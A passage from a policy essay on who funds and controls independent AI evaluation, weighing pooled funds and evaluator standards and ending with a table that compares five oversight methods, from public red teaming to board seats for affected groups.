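Pooled funding could also make evaluators more independent. If each developer paid into a common fund and the consortium assigned the work, an evaluator that published a damaging report about one company wouldn't lose that company's fee the following year. The fund could also reserve a share for newcomers. A tenth of a $60 million annual fund, for example, would pay for 20 grants of $300,000, each enough to support a small team for a year in many countries.

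But the people who control a shared fund can exclude outsiders more thoroughly than any single donor could. If developers held half the votes, they might favor evaluators who caused them little trouble. If established evaluators ran the accreditation, they could shut out newcomers. METR already receives money from several pooled funds, so pooling doesn't by itself direct money to new organizations. A consortium that wanted to widen participation would need rules for choosing new members, and probably some decision-makers who were neither developers nor evaluators.

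Evaluators have since begun to cooperate on a smaller scale. In 2025 the Collective Intelligence Project helped create the Independent AI Evaluators Forum, which sets operating standards for outside evaluation. It also lists AEF-1, the voluntary standard on access and independence, among its publications. A newcomer can cite a common standard when a developer offers poor terms, but must still find money to pay for salaries and computing. A pooled or government fund of the kind Anthropic favours would do more than a standard to change who can take part.

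The table compares the five methods. The last two rows describe proposals.

| Method | Who sets the question | Who sees the result | Who can publish it | Who can force a response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public red teaming | Organisers; Singapore's participants helped to define the harms in 2024 | Organisers see everything; participants see their own conversations | Organisers | Nobody, unless a regulator chooses to act |
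| Community-written tests | The authors; in Samiksha, researchers advised by local groups | The authors and their partners | The authors | Buyers who make a purchase depend on the result |
| Flaw reporting | The person who reports the flaw | That person and the developer | The developer; the finder too, perhaps after a delay | The developer's own panel, or an independent adjudicator with binding powers |
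| Citizens' panel on acceptable risk | The government writes the brief; the panel sets the limit | The panel, without dangerous technical details | The panel, if its mandate allows | The government, if the limit has legal force |
| Board seats for affected groups | A majority of the board | Board members, under confidentiality rules | The evaluator, within its agreement with the developer | Nobody, unless the evaluator's findings bind the developer |
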